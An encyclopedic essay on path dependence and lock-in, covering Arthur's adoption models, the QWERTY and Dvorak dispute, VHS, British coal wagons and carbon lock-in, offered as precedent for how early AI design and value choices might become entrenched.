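# Technological Path Dependence and Infrastructure Lock-in as Precedents for AI Entrenchment

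## What path dependence and lock-in mean

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present conditions. Economists, historians and political scientists use the idea to explain why a technical standard, a street plan or a law can stay in place long after the circumstances that produced it have gone. The standard examples are the QWERTY keyboard, the width of railway track, units of measurement, the frequency of electrical grids, and old software that is considered too risky to replace. The Stanford economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur gave the idea its modern form in the 1980s, and economists have argued ever since about how much it explains. If early choices in other technologies constrained later generations, then early choices about the design of AI systems, and about the values that training gives them, might do the same.

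### Definitions

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on where it ends up. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, used a term from probability theory to make this more precise, defining path-dependent processes as those that are not ergodic. Roughly speaking, a process is ergodic if its long-run result is the same whatever happened early on. For example, a drop of ink stirred into a glass of water leaves the water evenly grey wherever the drop landed.

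*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of cars arriving on an island that has no rule of the road. The drivers have no bias towards left or right, and at first they drive on both sides. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else adopts it. An observer who knew all the drivers' preferences could not predict which side would win, because something as small as a dog running into the road at the right moment could decide it.

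The island's drivers also end up in a lock-in, a state that is hard to leave even when many would prefer an alternative. In David's account, the system has settled around a stable resting point and leaves it only if an outside force or shock changes the situation. A lock-in need not be permanent, since shocks do occur, and it need not be bad, since the island is no worse off for driving on the left. Popular uses of the word tend to omit both points. David (2007), in *Path dependence*, used a separate name, "QWERTY-effects", for the case where uncoordinated markets lock in to an inefficient outcome.

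Persistence is a weaker term than path dependence or lock-in, because it means only that a feature has lasted a long time, for whatever reason. The feature may have lasted because it still suits its users as well as it ever did, so age alone is poor evidence of path dependence.

Durability is the least interesting reason a technology persists, and it is distinct from the others. If an old machine costs 60 a year to run, while a new one would cost 45 a year to run plus 30 a year to pay off, the owner sensibly keeps the old machine, because its purchase price is already spent. Puffert, an economic historian at the University of Warwick, calls this the most trivial form of path dependence and points out that it can last no longer than the machine does. None of the early nineteenth-century track or rolling stock is still in service, so durability cannot explain why more than half the world's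 railway routes still use the gauge that George Stephenson carried over from coal tramways.

Liebowitz and Margolis, who are critics of the idea, divide cases differently in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, according to how much harm they do. In "first-degree" path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no damage, as with inherited equipment. In the "second-degree" kind, the choice turns out to be regrettable, but nobody could have known better at the time. The "third-degree" kind is a remediable inefficiency, in which people could have recognised and reached a better alternative at a cost below the gain, but did not. Liebowitz and Margolis think only this kind challenges standard economics, and they doubt that it is common.

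David replied that this is the wrong test. If everyone knows that switching would leave them better off even after all its costs, rational people will switch, so lock-in defined that way hardly exists. He was interested in cases where switching costs more than it is worth, and where the path taken is what made it so costly. Both sides can be right about the same case, because a society may do well to keep the technology it has and still be worse off than if it had started with a different one.

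### David's three conditions

David named three features of a production system that together lead to lock-in. One is technical interrelatedness, which means that the parts of a system must fit each other, so nobody can change one part alone. When a railway's wheels wear out, it replaces them with wheels that fit the track, and when the track wears out, it lays new track that fits the wheels, so the gauge stays the same even after all the original equipment has been replaced.

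Another cause of lock-in is increasing returns to adoption, meaning that the more people adopt an option, the more attractive it becomes to the next adopter. On the supply side, producers learn from experience, so the product gets cheaper or better. On the demand side, a standard is worth more to each user when more people use it.

David called his remaining condition "quasi-irreversibility of investment", meaning that people cannot easily put their money, equipment or training to another use. He thought skills mattered more here than hardware. By the 1890s manufacturers could change a typewriter's keyboard cheaply, but retraining a typist was expensive, so manufacturers built machines with the keyboard typists already knew.

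Hard-to-reverse investment creates the switching cost, which is what a user or a society must spend or lose to move to an alternative. Interrelatedness and increasing returns, as Puffert notes, then make gradual change impractical and rapid change expensive, because many separate parties have to move together. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995), a short essay, describes the problem for a single firm. If the firm switches and its competitors do not, it pays for new equipment and retraining while they pay nothing, and it loses the benefit of using what everyone else uses. Each firm therefore stays put even where all of them would gain, after costs, from switching together. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a position in which no one can do better by moving alone.

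### From an early lead to lock-in

The simplest model of increasing returns is the Polya urn, which David used to describe the spread of a keyboard. The urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. After the first draw, the colour drawn has a two-in-three chance of coming up again, and if it does, a three-in-four chance on the third draw. The first three draws are therefore all the same colour half the time, while three flips of a fair coin all match a quarter of the time.

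Early luck matters in the urn, but it does not lead one colour to take over completely. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) shows that the urn can settle at any ratio of colours, such as 80 to 20 or 63 to 37. For one colour to displace the other, its chance of being drawn next must, roughly, exceed its share of the urn. David cites a theorem about that case by Arthur and the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski. It shows that when increasing returns have no upper bound, one colour's share goes to 100 percent with probability one, though nobody can know beforehand which colour it will be.

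Page, a political scientist, also warns against treating increasing returns and path dependence as the same thing. An urn can hold balls of four colours, where drawing red adds a maroon ball, drawing maroon adds a red one, and green and brown are paired the same way. Each draw makes the drawn colour less likely next time, so no colour has increasing returns, but the long-run balance between the two pairs still depends on the early draws. Conversely, if one option's returns grow fast enough compared with its rival's, it wins whatever happens at the start. Increasing returns are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the long-run outcome to depend on history.

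Arthur's own model, published in a journal in 1989, replaces the coloured balls with people who have preferences. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People arrive one at a time, each when their old equipment has just worn out, so they cannot wait. Half are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each takes whichever technology offers the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it. Nobody owns either technology, so no supplier can cut a price to win customers.

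The table below shows Puffert's version of the payoffs, with some columns omitted. Each column heading is the number of people who have already adopted the technology named in the row, and each cell gives the payoff at that number.

| Earlier adoptions of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-type choosing A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| R-type choosing B | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
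| S-type choosing A | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| S-type choosing B | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |

Ten adoptions add 1 to a technology's payoff, so each adoption adds 0.1. In an empty market, an S-type gets 10 from B and 8 from A, and chooses B. An S-type will choose A only if its lead makes up the 2-point difference, which takes a lead of more than 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 adoptions. If A has 80 adopters and B has 59, an S-type gets 16 from A and 15.9 from B, and chooses A despite naturally preferring B. R-types already choose A, so from this point every newcomer does, and A's lead keeps growing. The same happens in B's favor if B gets more than 20 adoptions ahead.

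Until then the lead moves like the running score in a coin-tossing game, up one for each R-type and down one for each S-type. Lock-in occurs when the lead reaches 21 in either direction, assuming that an adopter for whom the two technologies are tied at a lead of exactly 20 chooses the one their type naturally prefers. A fair coin-tossing score takes N² tosses on average to get N away from zero, so the average wait for lock-in is 21², or 441 adopters. The wait varies widely. About 7 runs in 100 lock in within the first hundred adopters, and about 8 in 100 are still open after a thousand. If A is ten ahead, it goes on to win 31 times in 42, or about 74 percent of the time.

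Increasing returns cause the lock-in in this model. Arthur also ran the contest with diminishing returns, where a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it (good dam sites run out, for example). Newcomers then choose whichever technology has fallen too far behind, and the market always ends up evenly split, whatever the order of arrival. But he found that two technologies with increasing returns can keep sharing the market if the gains from adoption eventually level off.

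### How a worse option can win

Neither outcome of the contest between R-types and S-types counts as a mistake, because about half the adopters get their favourite technology whichever one wins. To show that a mistake is possible, Arthur used another set of payoffs, in which everyone has the same tastes and B improves faster than A.

| Earlier adoptions of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
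|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone choosing A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Anyone choosing B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

With 30 adoptions each, both technologies have a payoff of 13, and beyond that B's is higher. But B never reaches 30 adoptions. The first person compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. If payoffs rise linearly with adoption, the next person compares 10.1 with 4, and the gap widens with each choice of A. A hundred people who all choose A collect 1,495 in total, but they would have collected 1,885 if they had all chosen B. This happens even though no one is careless or irrational and chance plays no part.

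Liebowitz and Margolis object that adopters who know the payoffs can see that B will be better for a large population, and that if a firm owns B, it can subsidise the first users and recover the money from later ones. The figures partly support this objection. Getting B started in an empty market takes a subsidy of 6 to the first adopter and a little less to each one after, or about 63 in all before people adopt B without a subsidy. That is small compared with the gain of 390 for a hundred adopters. But launching B costs about 140 once 30 people have taken A, and about 380 once 90 have. Arthur accordingly advised governments to act early if they act at all, though he conceded that early on nobody may know which technology deserves the help.

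Puffert replies to the critics mainly by arguing that real adopters do not know in advance how each technology's payoff will change as more people adopt it. They may wrongly expect the leading technology to stay ahead, and by the time the evidence shows otherwise, switching is no longer easy. He accepts that ownership and foresight can override early accidents, and thinks Arthur's assumptions fit best where no one owns the competing technologies and no one can see far ahead. Arthur's model proves that a worse option can win even when adopters act sensibly, but case histories are needed to establish how often this happens.

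### The argument from precedent

Those histories supply the material for an argument about AI, which has four premises:

1. Early choices outlast the reasons for them.
2. Identifiable mechanisms, and not merit alone, hold them in place.
3. AI is subject to those mechanisms at least as strongly.
4. Escape is slow, costly or uncertain.

Early choices about AI may therefore bind later generations. "Choices" here covers both architecture and embedded values. Architecture is the basic design of a model, such as the transformer used in today's large language models. Embedded values are the dispositions and priorities that training gives a system, whether or not its makers intended them.

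Each premise can fail separately. Famous examples support the claim that some choices outlast their reasons, but they reveal little about how many do, because choices that people dropped within a decade rarely become case studies. Arthur cautions historians against assuming that the technology that won must have been superior. Assuming that an old standard must be inferior because it is old is no safer. The premise about AI rests on an analogy, and software differs from rails and typists in ways that could make entrenchment more or less likely. As for escape, "slow, costly or uncertain" does not mean "impossible". The stronger claim that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do, could make a lock-in permanent needs additional premises.

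One can compare the historical cases by asking how long each choice lasted, what it cost to keep, what it cost to abandon, and what ended it or failed to. Britain's small coal wagons, a case Puffert reviews, suited the railways and collieries of the mid-nineteenth century and stayed in use until after the Second World War. Keeping them was expensive, since the historian Scott estimated that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent. Van Vleck had defended the small wagons as suited to small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from those. Replacing the wagons was also expensive, because the law obliged railways either to carry the old ones at set rates or to compensate their owners heavily, and because the savings would come only after most of the old fleet had gone. Nationalisation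 of both the railways and the mines ended the lock-in.

Much of the cost of leaving thus came from property law and fell once the law changed, so it is a poor guide to whether the wagons were worth keeping. The cost of staying can also be misleading, because it tends to go unnoticed in ordinary budgets. David observes that societies spend a great deal on patches and workarounds for old decisions and record the spending as productive investment, when part of it is the deferred cost of deciding in haste.

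An early choice can leave later people with a deferred cost of that kind, a missing option, or a decision they had no chance to bargain over, and the differences matter more over longer time spans. People who inherit a cost can still do what they want by paying more, but paying more does not help if the option has been removed. Liebowitz and Margolis define path dependence as an action today that changes the set of choices available later. Arthur's example is the steam car, which might have rivalled petrol if its development had continued, but buyers decades later had no well-developed steam car to choose. Whether they face a higher cost or a missing option, people who were not yet born could not bargain over the original decision, a problem that David separates from the ordinary difficulty of getting living people to coordinate.

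An early choice can also influence what later people value. Denying women the vote, in Page's example, affected how they saw themselves in relation to men and continued to influence their actions after they won it. Arthur's model cannot represent this effect because its S-types keep preferring B however many of them end up with A. They can therefore recognize that they have lost something. People whose preferences had shifted along with the technology might say they were content, and comparing the cost of staying with the cost of leaving would then not reveal the problem.

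## Inferior standards and the QWERTY dispute

Arthur's model shows that a worse option can win. Economists have debated whether this has actually happened, and have focused mainly on the typewriter keyboard. David (1985) argued that competition had driven the typewriter industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system". Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. They disagree with David about how much faster people could type on other keyboards, why rival keyboards disappeared, and what counts as an inferior standard.

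### David's account

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a "Type Writer" in 1867. Each key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see it land. If two typebars clashed and one stuck near the printing point, every later keystroke printed the same letter again, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. Sholes first arranged the keys alphabetically, then spent about six years rearranging them to make clashes rarer. In 1873 the gunmaker E. Remington and Sons took on manufacturing, and its mechanics finished the layout.

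QWERTY had only a small lead at that point. The machine cost $125, the economy was in a slump, and by 1878 the business was close to bankruptcy. David estimates that the United States had not much more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Meanwhile, rival inventors were removing the mechanical reason for the layout. Some built machines whose typebars struck from above or from the front, where the typist could see the print. Others eliminated typebars, including Lucien Crandall, who put the type on a revolving sleeve. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer, which also had no typebars, came with an "Ideal" keyboard. Its home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell over 70 percent of English words.

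David argues that touch typing decided the contest. Teachers developed it in the late 1880s for Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Businesses that bought QWERTY machines could then hire from a larger pool of trained typists, and people learning to type could expect to find more QWERTY machines in offices. Employers had little reason to break this cycle by training staff on another layout, because a trained typist could take the skill to a competitor. Expectations may also have helped QWERTY, since people have a reason to choose the keyboard they think will become the standard.

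By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on "the Universal", a front-stroke machine with a four-row QWERTY keyboard. QWERTY was thus already in use on machines without the mechanism that had led to the layout. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars followed by offering QWERTY as an option.

David cited the Dvorak Simplified Keyboard as evidence that the industry had settled on the wrong layout. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented the keyboard with W. L. Dealey in 1936. David reported that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that faster typing on it would make up the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

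### The Navy study and later tests

Liebowitz and Margolis had trouble finding the Navy report. They write in *Typing Errors*, a 1996 version of their argument for the magazine Reason, that they tried the Navy's own library and the Library of Congress before locating a copy with Dvorak International, an organisation based in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. The Navy's 1944 experiment compared typists retrained on Dvorak with others who got further training on QWERTY.

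| | Dvorak group | QWERTY group |
|---|---|---|
| Typists | 14 | 18 |
| Starting speed, words per minute | 32 | 29 |
| Final speed, words per minute | 56 | about 37 |
| Reported gain | 75% | 28% |
| Basis of starting speed | first test | average of first four tests |
| Basis of final speed | last test | average of last four tests |
| IQ and dexterity scores given | yes | no |

The difference in measurement worked against QWERTY. Three typists in the QWERTY group had net scores of zero on their first test, which was the report's stated reason for averaging. But typists improve as they practise, so averaging the first four tests raises the starting speed, and averaging the last four lowers the final one. Using numbers in the report's footnotes, Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone had cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Correcting for it would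 close more than half of the gap between the groups. Differences between the typists may explain some of the rest. The Dvorak group had close to average IQs and well above average dexterity but typed slowly for their ability, so they might have improved a good deal on any keyboard.

Dvorak was also a lieutenant commander and the Navy's leading specialist in time-and-motion analysis. According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak ran the experiment himself while owning the patent. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that the Navy went on to order several thousand Dvorak typewriters, but the Treasury blocked the purchase. Dvorak's involvement in the experiment makes the ten-day figure useless as evidence, though it doesn't prove that his keyboard is no faster. The figure was also hard to believe. The Reason article calculates that it implies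 a return of 2,200 percent a year, which employers with large typing pools would hardly have turned down.

In the mid-1950s the US government considered switching to Dvorak, and its General Services Administration commissioned Strong to test the idea. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day. They took well over 25 days, or more than 100 hours, to regain their old QWERTY speeds. He then added ten QWERTY typists of matching skill and gave both groups further training, and the QWERTY group improved faster. His 1956 report advised against the change. Two later studies found similar retraining times. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 percent faster on Dvorak after 104 hours, and typists at Oregon State University had reached 97.6 percent of their old speed after 100 hours.

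Strong's experiment tested whether employers should retrain their existing typists. It is much weaker evidence about which layout suits someone who has learned neither, because all his Dvorak typists had QWERTY habits to unlearn.

Ergonomic studies address that question more directly. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) lists the three that Liebowitz and Margolis cite, which put Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. Liebowitz and Margolis take this to mean that Dvorak has no clear advantage. Puffert reports that Donald Norman, a leading authority on ergonomics, puts QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10 percent. These figures are small compared with the Navy's, but Kay points out that in an ordinary market even a lead of a few percent in a product's main function should win customers, unless something blocks them.

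### Why the rival keyboards lost

Popular histories credit QWERTY's victory to a single contest, held in Cincinnati in July 1888. Frank McGurrin, touch typing on a Remington, easily beat Louis Taub, who hunted for the keys on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found that such contests were common and that Remington did not always win. Less than three weeks after Cincinnati, the Caligraph typist Thomas Osborne reached 126 words a minute in Toronto.

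One lucky contest did not settle the matter, and Puffert notes that David never claimed it had. In David's fuller account, the contest mattered modestly because it showed that eight-finger touch typing worked at a time when schools and manuals taught it only for QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves. Most offices buying a typewriter in the 1880s and 1890s did not yet employ a typist, and manufacturers were still running placement services for typists in 1923. But Liebowitz and Margolis give no evidence that manufacturers offered this training while QWERTY was pulling ahead.

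Puffert thinks that whether the early history was path-dependent depends largely on how much typing instruction came from manufacturers rather than independent schools, and neither side has supplied the numbers. Liebowitz and Margolis also infer that manufacturers adopted QWERTY because it worked best. This is plausible, but manufacturers would also have adopted it if it was simply the layout most typists knew.

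### The machine behind the layout

Kay instead worked out what QWERTY did inside Sholes's machine. The typebars hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam when struck in succession. Only 26 of the 44 bars carried letters, so the digits and punctuation marks could separate some letters but not all. The linkage took keys alternately from two rows, so neighbours in the ring were not neighbours on the keyboard. On the 1873 machine, the ring had two runs of adjoining letters, AQ and SZCDXFVGBHNJ. Hardly any English words contain two neighbours from these runs together, in either order.

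To test this, Kay counted such pairs in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has 145,000 words. With QWERTY, consecutive letters would have used neighbouring bars only 146 times, about once every 1,000 words, and half of these cases were in proper names or forms of "neighbor" and "enjoy". In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), Kay did the same with Dickens and a slightly different Remington from 1896. The table shows how often a typist would have struck two neighbouring bars in succession with each layout on these machines.

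| Layout | Twain, *Life on the Mississippi* | Dickens, *A Tale of Two Cities* |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | 158 |
| Dvorak | 2,358 | 5,099 |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | 9,649 |

Kay found that the alphabetical keyboard Sholes began with already kept apart every pair on standard lists of common letter pairs, which undermines the familiar story that he created QWERTY to separate them. QWERTY improved on that keyboard by making sure that the letters which had to hang side by side were ones that English almost never puts together. Sholes's correspondence also undermines the story that he meant to slow typists down. He worried constantly about speed, and in 1877 he was calculating how small a fraction of a second a machine could lose on each stroke before the typist fell behind.

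Keyboards in other languages suggest that somebody at Remington understood the principle. Z is rare in English but common in Italian, as in "piazza" and "grazie", and Italian typewriters had W where QWERTY has Z. In a novel by Manzoni, the letter pairs affected by this swap occur 3,375 times with the English layout and 3 times with the Italian one. French and German keyboards have similar swaps. Spanish-speaking countries, however, got QWERTY, even though the English layout produces 1,330 of these pairs in a Spanish novel and the Italian layout produces one. Kay suggests that manufacturers thought a Spanish version wasn't worth the trouble. The Spanish case looks more like the influence of American exporters than a sign of QWERTY's merit, which is how Liebowitz and Margolis had interpreted its spread abroad.

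Kay counted opportunities for jams, not actual jams, although his trials on an 1896 Remington confirmed that a single typebar between two others is enough to keep them from jamming. The comparison with Dvorak also needs care because Dvorak designed his keyboard sixty years after QWERTY, for different machines. The comparison shows how well QWERTY suited Sholes's typewriter, but not how QWERTY compared with the Ideal keyboard on a machine that had no typebars to jam.

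### Design or accident

Galbraith and Kay go further and argue that QWERTY was part of a strategy for protecting an invention. They examined about 600 letters and documents from the papers of James Densmore, Sholes's partner and financial backer. American courts did not allow patents on abstract principles, so to patent the keyboard Sholes would have had to explain why he put the letters where he did. Instead, a patent he filed in 1875 shows the QWERTY keyboard in a drawing but makes no claim about it. On their account, the drawing stopped anyone else from patenting the layout, while the reason for the layout stayed secret. The Dvorak patent, by contrast, has thirteen claims that explain its logic in detail.

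The evidence that Sholes and Densmore intended all this is thin. Few of the letters mention the keyboard and none explains the layout, which Galbraith and Kay take as a sign of secrecy. But they also say that QWERTY would have seemed like just another technical fix, so there may have been no secret to keep. In November 1872 Densmore wrote to his stepson on a machine with a changed keyboard. He remarked that he had to unlearn the old one as well as learn the new, and that it was better to have all the machines alike. One of the keyboard's creators had therefore found out how hard it was to switch before Remington sold any machines.

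A layout that suited an obsolete machine does not clearly support or refute David, and Kay has changed his view on the question, although his count for QWERTY in the Twain text was 146 throughout. In his 2011 paper, he argued that the result strongly supported David and Arthur, because a temporary problem with typebars had determined what everyone used afterwards. By 2013, he still accepted that QWERTY had become locked in, but denied that it was inferior or accidental and claimed that it would win every time if history were rerun. Galbraith and Kay now reject path dependence altogether as an explanation for QWERTY.

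Part of the disagreement comes from the word "accident". David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, explained that he meant an event whose causes had nothing to do with the issue that later observers care about, not a random or irrational one. The arrangement of typebars in a ring has nothing to do with what suits a person at a laptop, so QWERTY can be both carefully engineered and an accident in David's sense. Kay's work refutes the common textbook claim that the layout was a fluke or a blunder, and it makes "the wrong system" a poor description of QWERTY in the 1870s.

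If QWERTY would win every time, its victory would not be path-dependent and David would be wrong. But in Kay's rerun, QWERTY competes against Dvorak on Remington's kind of machine, and the choice of machine was itself one of the early events. If Remington had taken up a typewriter without typebars, or schools had first taught touch typing on the Ideal keyboard, QWERTY's resistance to jamming would have mattered little. Nobody has shown that QWERTY would still have won in those cases.

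QWERTY's engineering advantage also ended quickly. Underwood introduced an influential front-stroke typewriter in 1897, and Kay finds that Dvorak would have been less prone to jams than QWERTY on such machines. In the early 1960s, IBM's Selectric, which used a single ball of type, eliminated jams for every layout. Galbraith and Kay estimate that Sholes's principle was useful for about 25 years, and QWERTY has since lasted about five times that long.

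They explain its survival by other merits. Typists are faster when their hands alternate, and QWERTY makes them alternate on four of the five most common three-letter sequences in English. Most people do not type fast enough to gain much from a better layout. Anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with free software, but few do. This is the best evidence that the gains are small, but it does not rule out lock-in, because users who switch still have to retrain. As Puffert observes, few people want to learn a layout that they cannot count on finding wherever they go.

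### The test of remediability

On Liebowitz and Margolis's scale, QWERTY is a first-degree case if no other layout is better. It is a second-degree case if Dvorak is better but nobody could have known that in the 1890s and changing now would cost too much. They read David's remark about the wrong system as claiming a third-degree case, a remediable inefficiency. Puffert thinks they misread him, since the remark takes up less than a sentence and David proposed no remedy.

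A rough calculation shows why the test is hard for Dvorak to meet. If retraining takes 100 hours, as Strong's and the later studies suggest, and the typist then works 5 percent faster, recovering the time takes 2,000 hours of typing. That is about a year for a full-time typist and eight years for someone who types for an hour each working day. With an advantage of 2 percent it takes 5,000 hours, and with Norman's 10 percent it takes 1,000. These figures overstate Dvorak's benefit, because Strong found that QWERTY typists also get faster if they spend the hours practising. Beginners have nothing to unlearn, so their only obstacle is that everyone else uses QWERTY.

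David objected when critics treated the failure to switch keyboards as evidence that QWERTY was not inferior. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David replied that this amounts to saying markets cannot fail because markets would correct any failure. A switch can also be unprofitable for one firm alone but profitable if everyone switches together.

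David thought that anyone who says the market chose the best option also bears a burden of proof, because standard theory no longer predicts that outcome where increasing returns are strong. But the theory does not therefore predict a bad outcome, and David did not estimate the loss. He did argue that comparing keyboards only as they are today is misleading, because the losses on manual typewriters and the cost of workarounds also count.

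Liebowitz and Margolis are more convincing on the size of the loss, because they have shown that the dramatic figures for Dvorak were unreliable and nobody has responded with a profitable plan for retraining typists. David's case is stronger on the history, because the layout plainly outlasted its mechanical purpose and he can point to the early teaching of touch typing as a reason. QWERTY has lasted for more than 150 years, despite better machines and free software. Skilled typists lose perhaps 2 to 10 percent of their speed by keeping it, and each would need about 100 hours to switch.

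### Video recorders and coal wagons

Arthur's example of VHS against Betamax, the two videocassette systems that competed from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, has a similar weakness, because VHS was probably not the worse product. Arthur suggested tentatively that the market had chosen wrongly if Betamax had the better picture. Liebowitz and Margolis presented substantial evidence that Betamax was not the better system for consumers, and its early cassettes were too short to record a whole American football game. Cusumano and colleagues, in a study that Puffert reviews, found that increasing returns still played a part. Manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others backing it, and rental shops later drove Betamax out of the market by stocking more films for the more popular system.

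Britain's small coal wagons are a much better candidate for a costly lock-in than QWERTY. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them as "silly little bobtailed carriages" in 1915, so a lack of foresight cannot explain their survival. Scott put the possible savings at 56 percent, far more than ergonomists have claimed for any keyboard.

Van Vleck estimated much smaller possible savings than Scott did, largely because she assumed that the regulations and the ownership of the wagons would stay the same, while Scott assumed that both could change. They therefore disagreed about which obstacles to treat as fixed, and the test of remediability depends on the same decision.

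The case partly supports both sides. Liebowitz and Margolis are right that an inferior arrangement survives only when changing it costs too much, and the railways could not have made replacement profitable. But the obstacle was largely the wagon owners' legal rights, and the improvement came soon after nationalisation removed that obstacle. Puffert concludes that this appears to be the third-degree path dependence whose existence Liebowitz and Margolis doubted. He is not certain, because Scott did not ask whether the savings would have covered the cost of changing the law and the ownership. Nationalisation does not answer that question, because it covered two whole industries, not just their wagons.

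Puffert thinks remediability is a useful test for a government deciding whether to step in, but that failing the test is a bad reason to dismiss a case. If waste on the scale of the coal wagons is only second-degree, then second-degree path dependence can do serious damage. The degrees also leave out who gains and who loses, which mattered here because the rules protected the wagon owners at the railways' expense. A railway manager in the 1920s had to take those rules as given, and for him replacing the wagons did not pay. Parliament could have changed the rules, so it may have been able to remedy a problem that the manager could not.

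## Carbon lock-in in energy systems

Britain's coal wagons lasted because equipment, ownership and law all fitted one another. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, made a similar argument about fossil fuels. He claimed that industrial economies had become locked into coal, oil and gas because their technologies and institutions developed together and supported each other. He called this combination a "techno-institutional complex" and thought it could keep out cleaner technologies even when they cost no more. He described the lock-in as persistent but not permanent.

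### How technology and institutions support each other

Unruh's main example is electricity. A government approves a new power station, and the larger system makes electricity cheaper and more reliable. More households then connect and inventors find new uses for electricity, so demand rises and regulators approve another station to meet it.

Electricity grids came to rely on large power stations. In the 1880s Edison's direct current could travel less than 2 km, so it needed many small generators close to customers. Westinghouse's alternating current could travel much further, so a company could build one big station near its fuel supply. Alternating current became the standard, and regional or national monopolies with very large plants followed.

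Other institutions then adapt to the established energy system. Universities train engineers for it, and students prefer skills that employers already want. Between 1952 and 1995, American companies funded nearly 90 percent of their investment from their own earnings, so firms skilled in existing technology controlled most of the money for new equipment. Banks prefer borrowers with collateral and a record of repayment, which also favours established firms. Regulators can lose their jobs over a blackout, so they tend to approve familiar designs, and some later work for the companies they regulated.

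Users and political interests also reinforce carbon lock-in, and Unruh's examples of this come mostly from cars. Makers of cement, rubber and paving brick joined motorists in lobbying the American government for roads. More roads led to more driving, and fuel taxes paid for more roads. People arranged their homes and jobs around the car and then resisted limits on it. In 1995 the United States repealed the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit it had introduced to save oil.

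Unruh offered this as a narrative, without a formal model, and called his diagrams "extremely rudimentary". His claim that worthwhile alternatives were going unused relies on engineering studies, which often found equipment that would save both energy and money. Economists who model the whole economy tend to reply that such equipment must have hidden costs, or firms would have bought it. McCloskey assumed the same in asking about the insurance company and its typists. Unruh cites a 1980 British government study that found cost-effective ways to cut the country's energy use per unit of output by 20 percent. By 1990 the country had made those savings, and a second study found another 20 percent. This is good evidence that profitable improvements can go unused for years, but it also suggests that people eventually adopt them.

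The electricity loop explains the growth of electricity better than it explains the use of coal. A refrigerator runs equally well on electricity from any source, so most people in the loop have no stake in which fuel generates it, whereas drivers of petrol cars need petrol.

### Infrastructure, institutions and behaviour

*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016), a literature review that Unruh co-wrote, divides carbon lock-in into three types. One of them, infrastructural lock-in, comes from long-lived equipment, including equipment that emits little itself. Pipelines and refineries have few uses apart from fossil fuels, so their owners have good reason to defend those fuels. According to estimates in the review, making it worthwhile to replace existing equipment early would take a carbon tax of up to $100 per tonne of CO2 for a coal power plant and over $1,000 per tonne for a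 petrol or diesel car.

Institutional lock-in comes from laws, agencies and policies. Unlike the accidents in Arthur's model, it is often deliberate, because people who benefit from an arrangement design the rules to protect it. Energy companies, for example, use their income to lobby for rules that increase it. The same mechanism can protect low-carbon energy. France responded to the oil embargoes of the 1970s by investing heavily in nuclear power, which grew from 25 percent of its electricity in 1980 to 75 percent in 2012. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima did not visibly change that course. In Britain, which faced the same embargoes, the nuclear share rose only from 12 to 19 percent.

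Behavioural lock-in comes from habits and social norms, and commuting by car is the best-studied example. People who drive every day stop comparing the alternatives. In one experiment, drivers who received a free one-month bus pass were still taking the bus more often a month after it expired. Longer-term effects are doubtful. A review of 77 studies on changing travel habits rated fewer than a fifth as methodologically strong, and only half of those found that car use fell.

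### Committed emissions

Infrastructural lock-in is the easiest type to quantify. Researchers use committed emissions, the future emissions expected if existing equipment runs for its normal lifetime. They multiply each plant's annual emissions by its remaining years of life and add up the results.

A 1-gigawatt (GW) coal plant that runs at an average of 53 percent of its capacity produces about 4.64 million megawatt-hours a year (1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.53). If it emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, its annual emissions are about 4.2 million tonnes. The table shows the plant's committed emissions, in millions of tonnes, by its current age and its age at closure.

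| Present age | Closes at 25 | Closes at 40 | Closes at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 104 | 167 | 209 |
| 10 years | 63 | 125 | 167 |
| 35 years | – | 21 | 63 |

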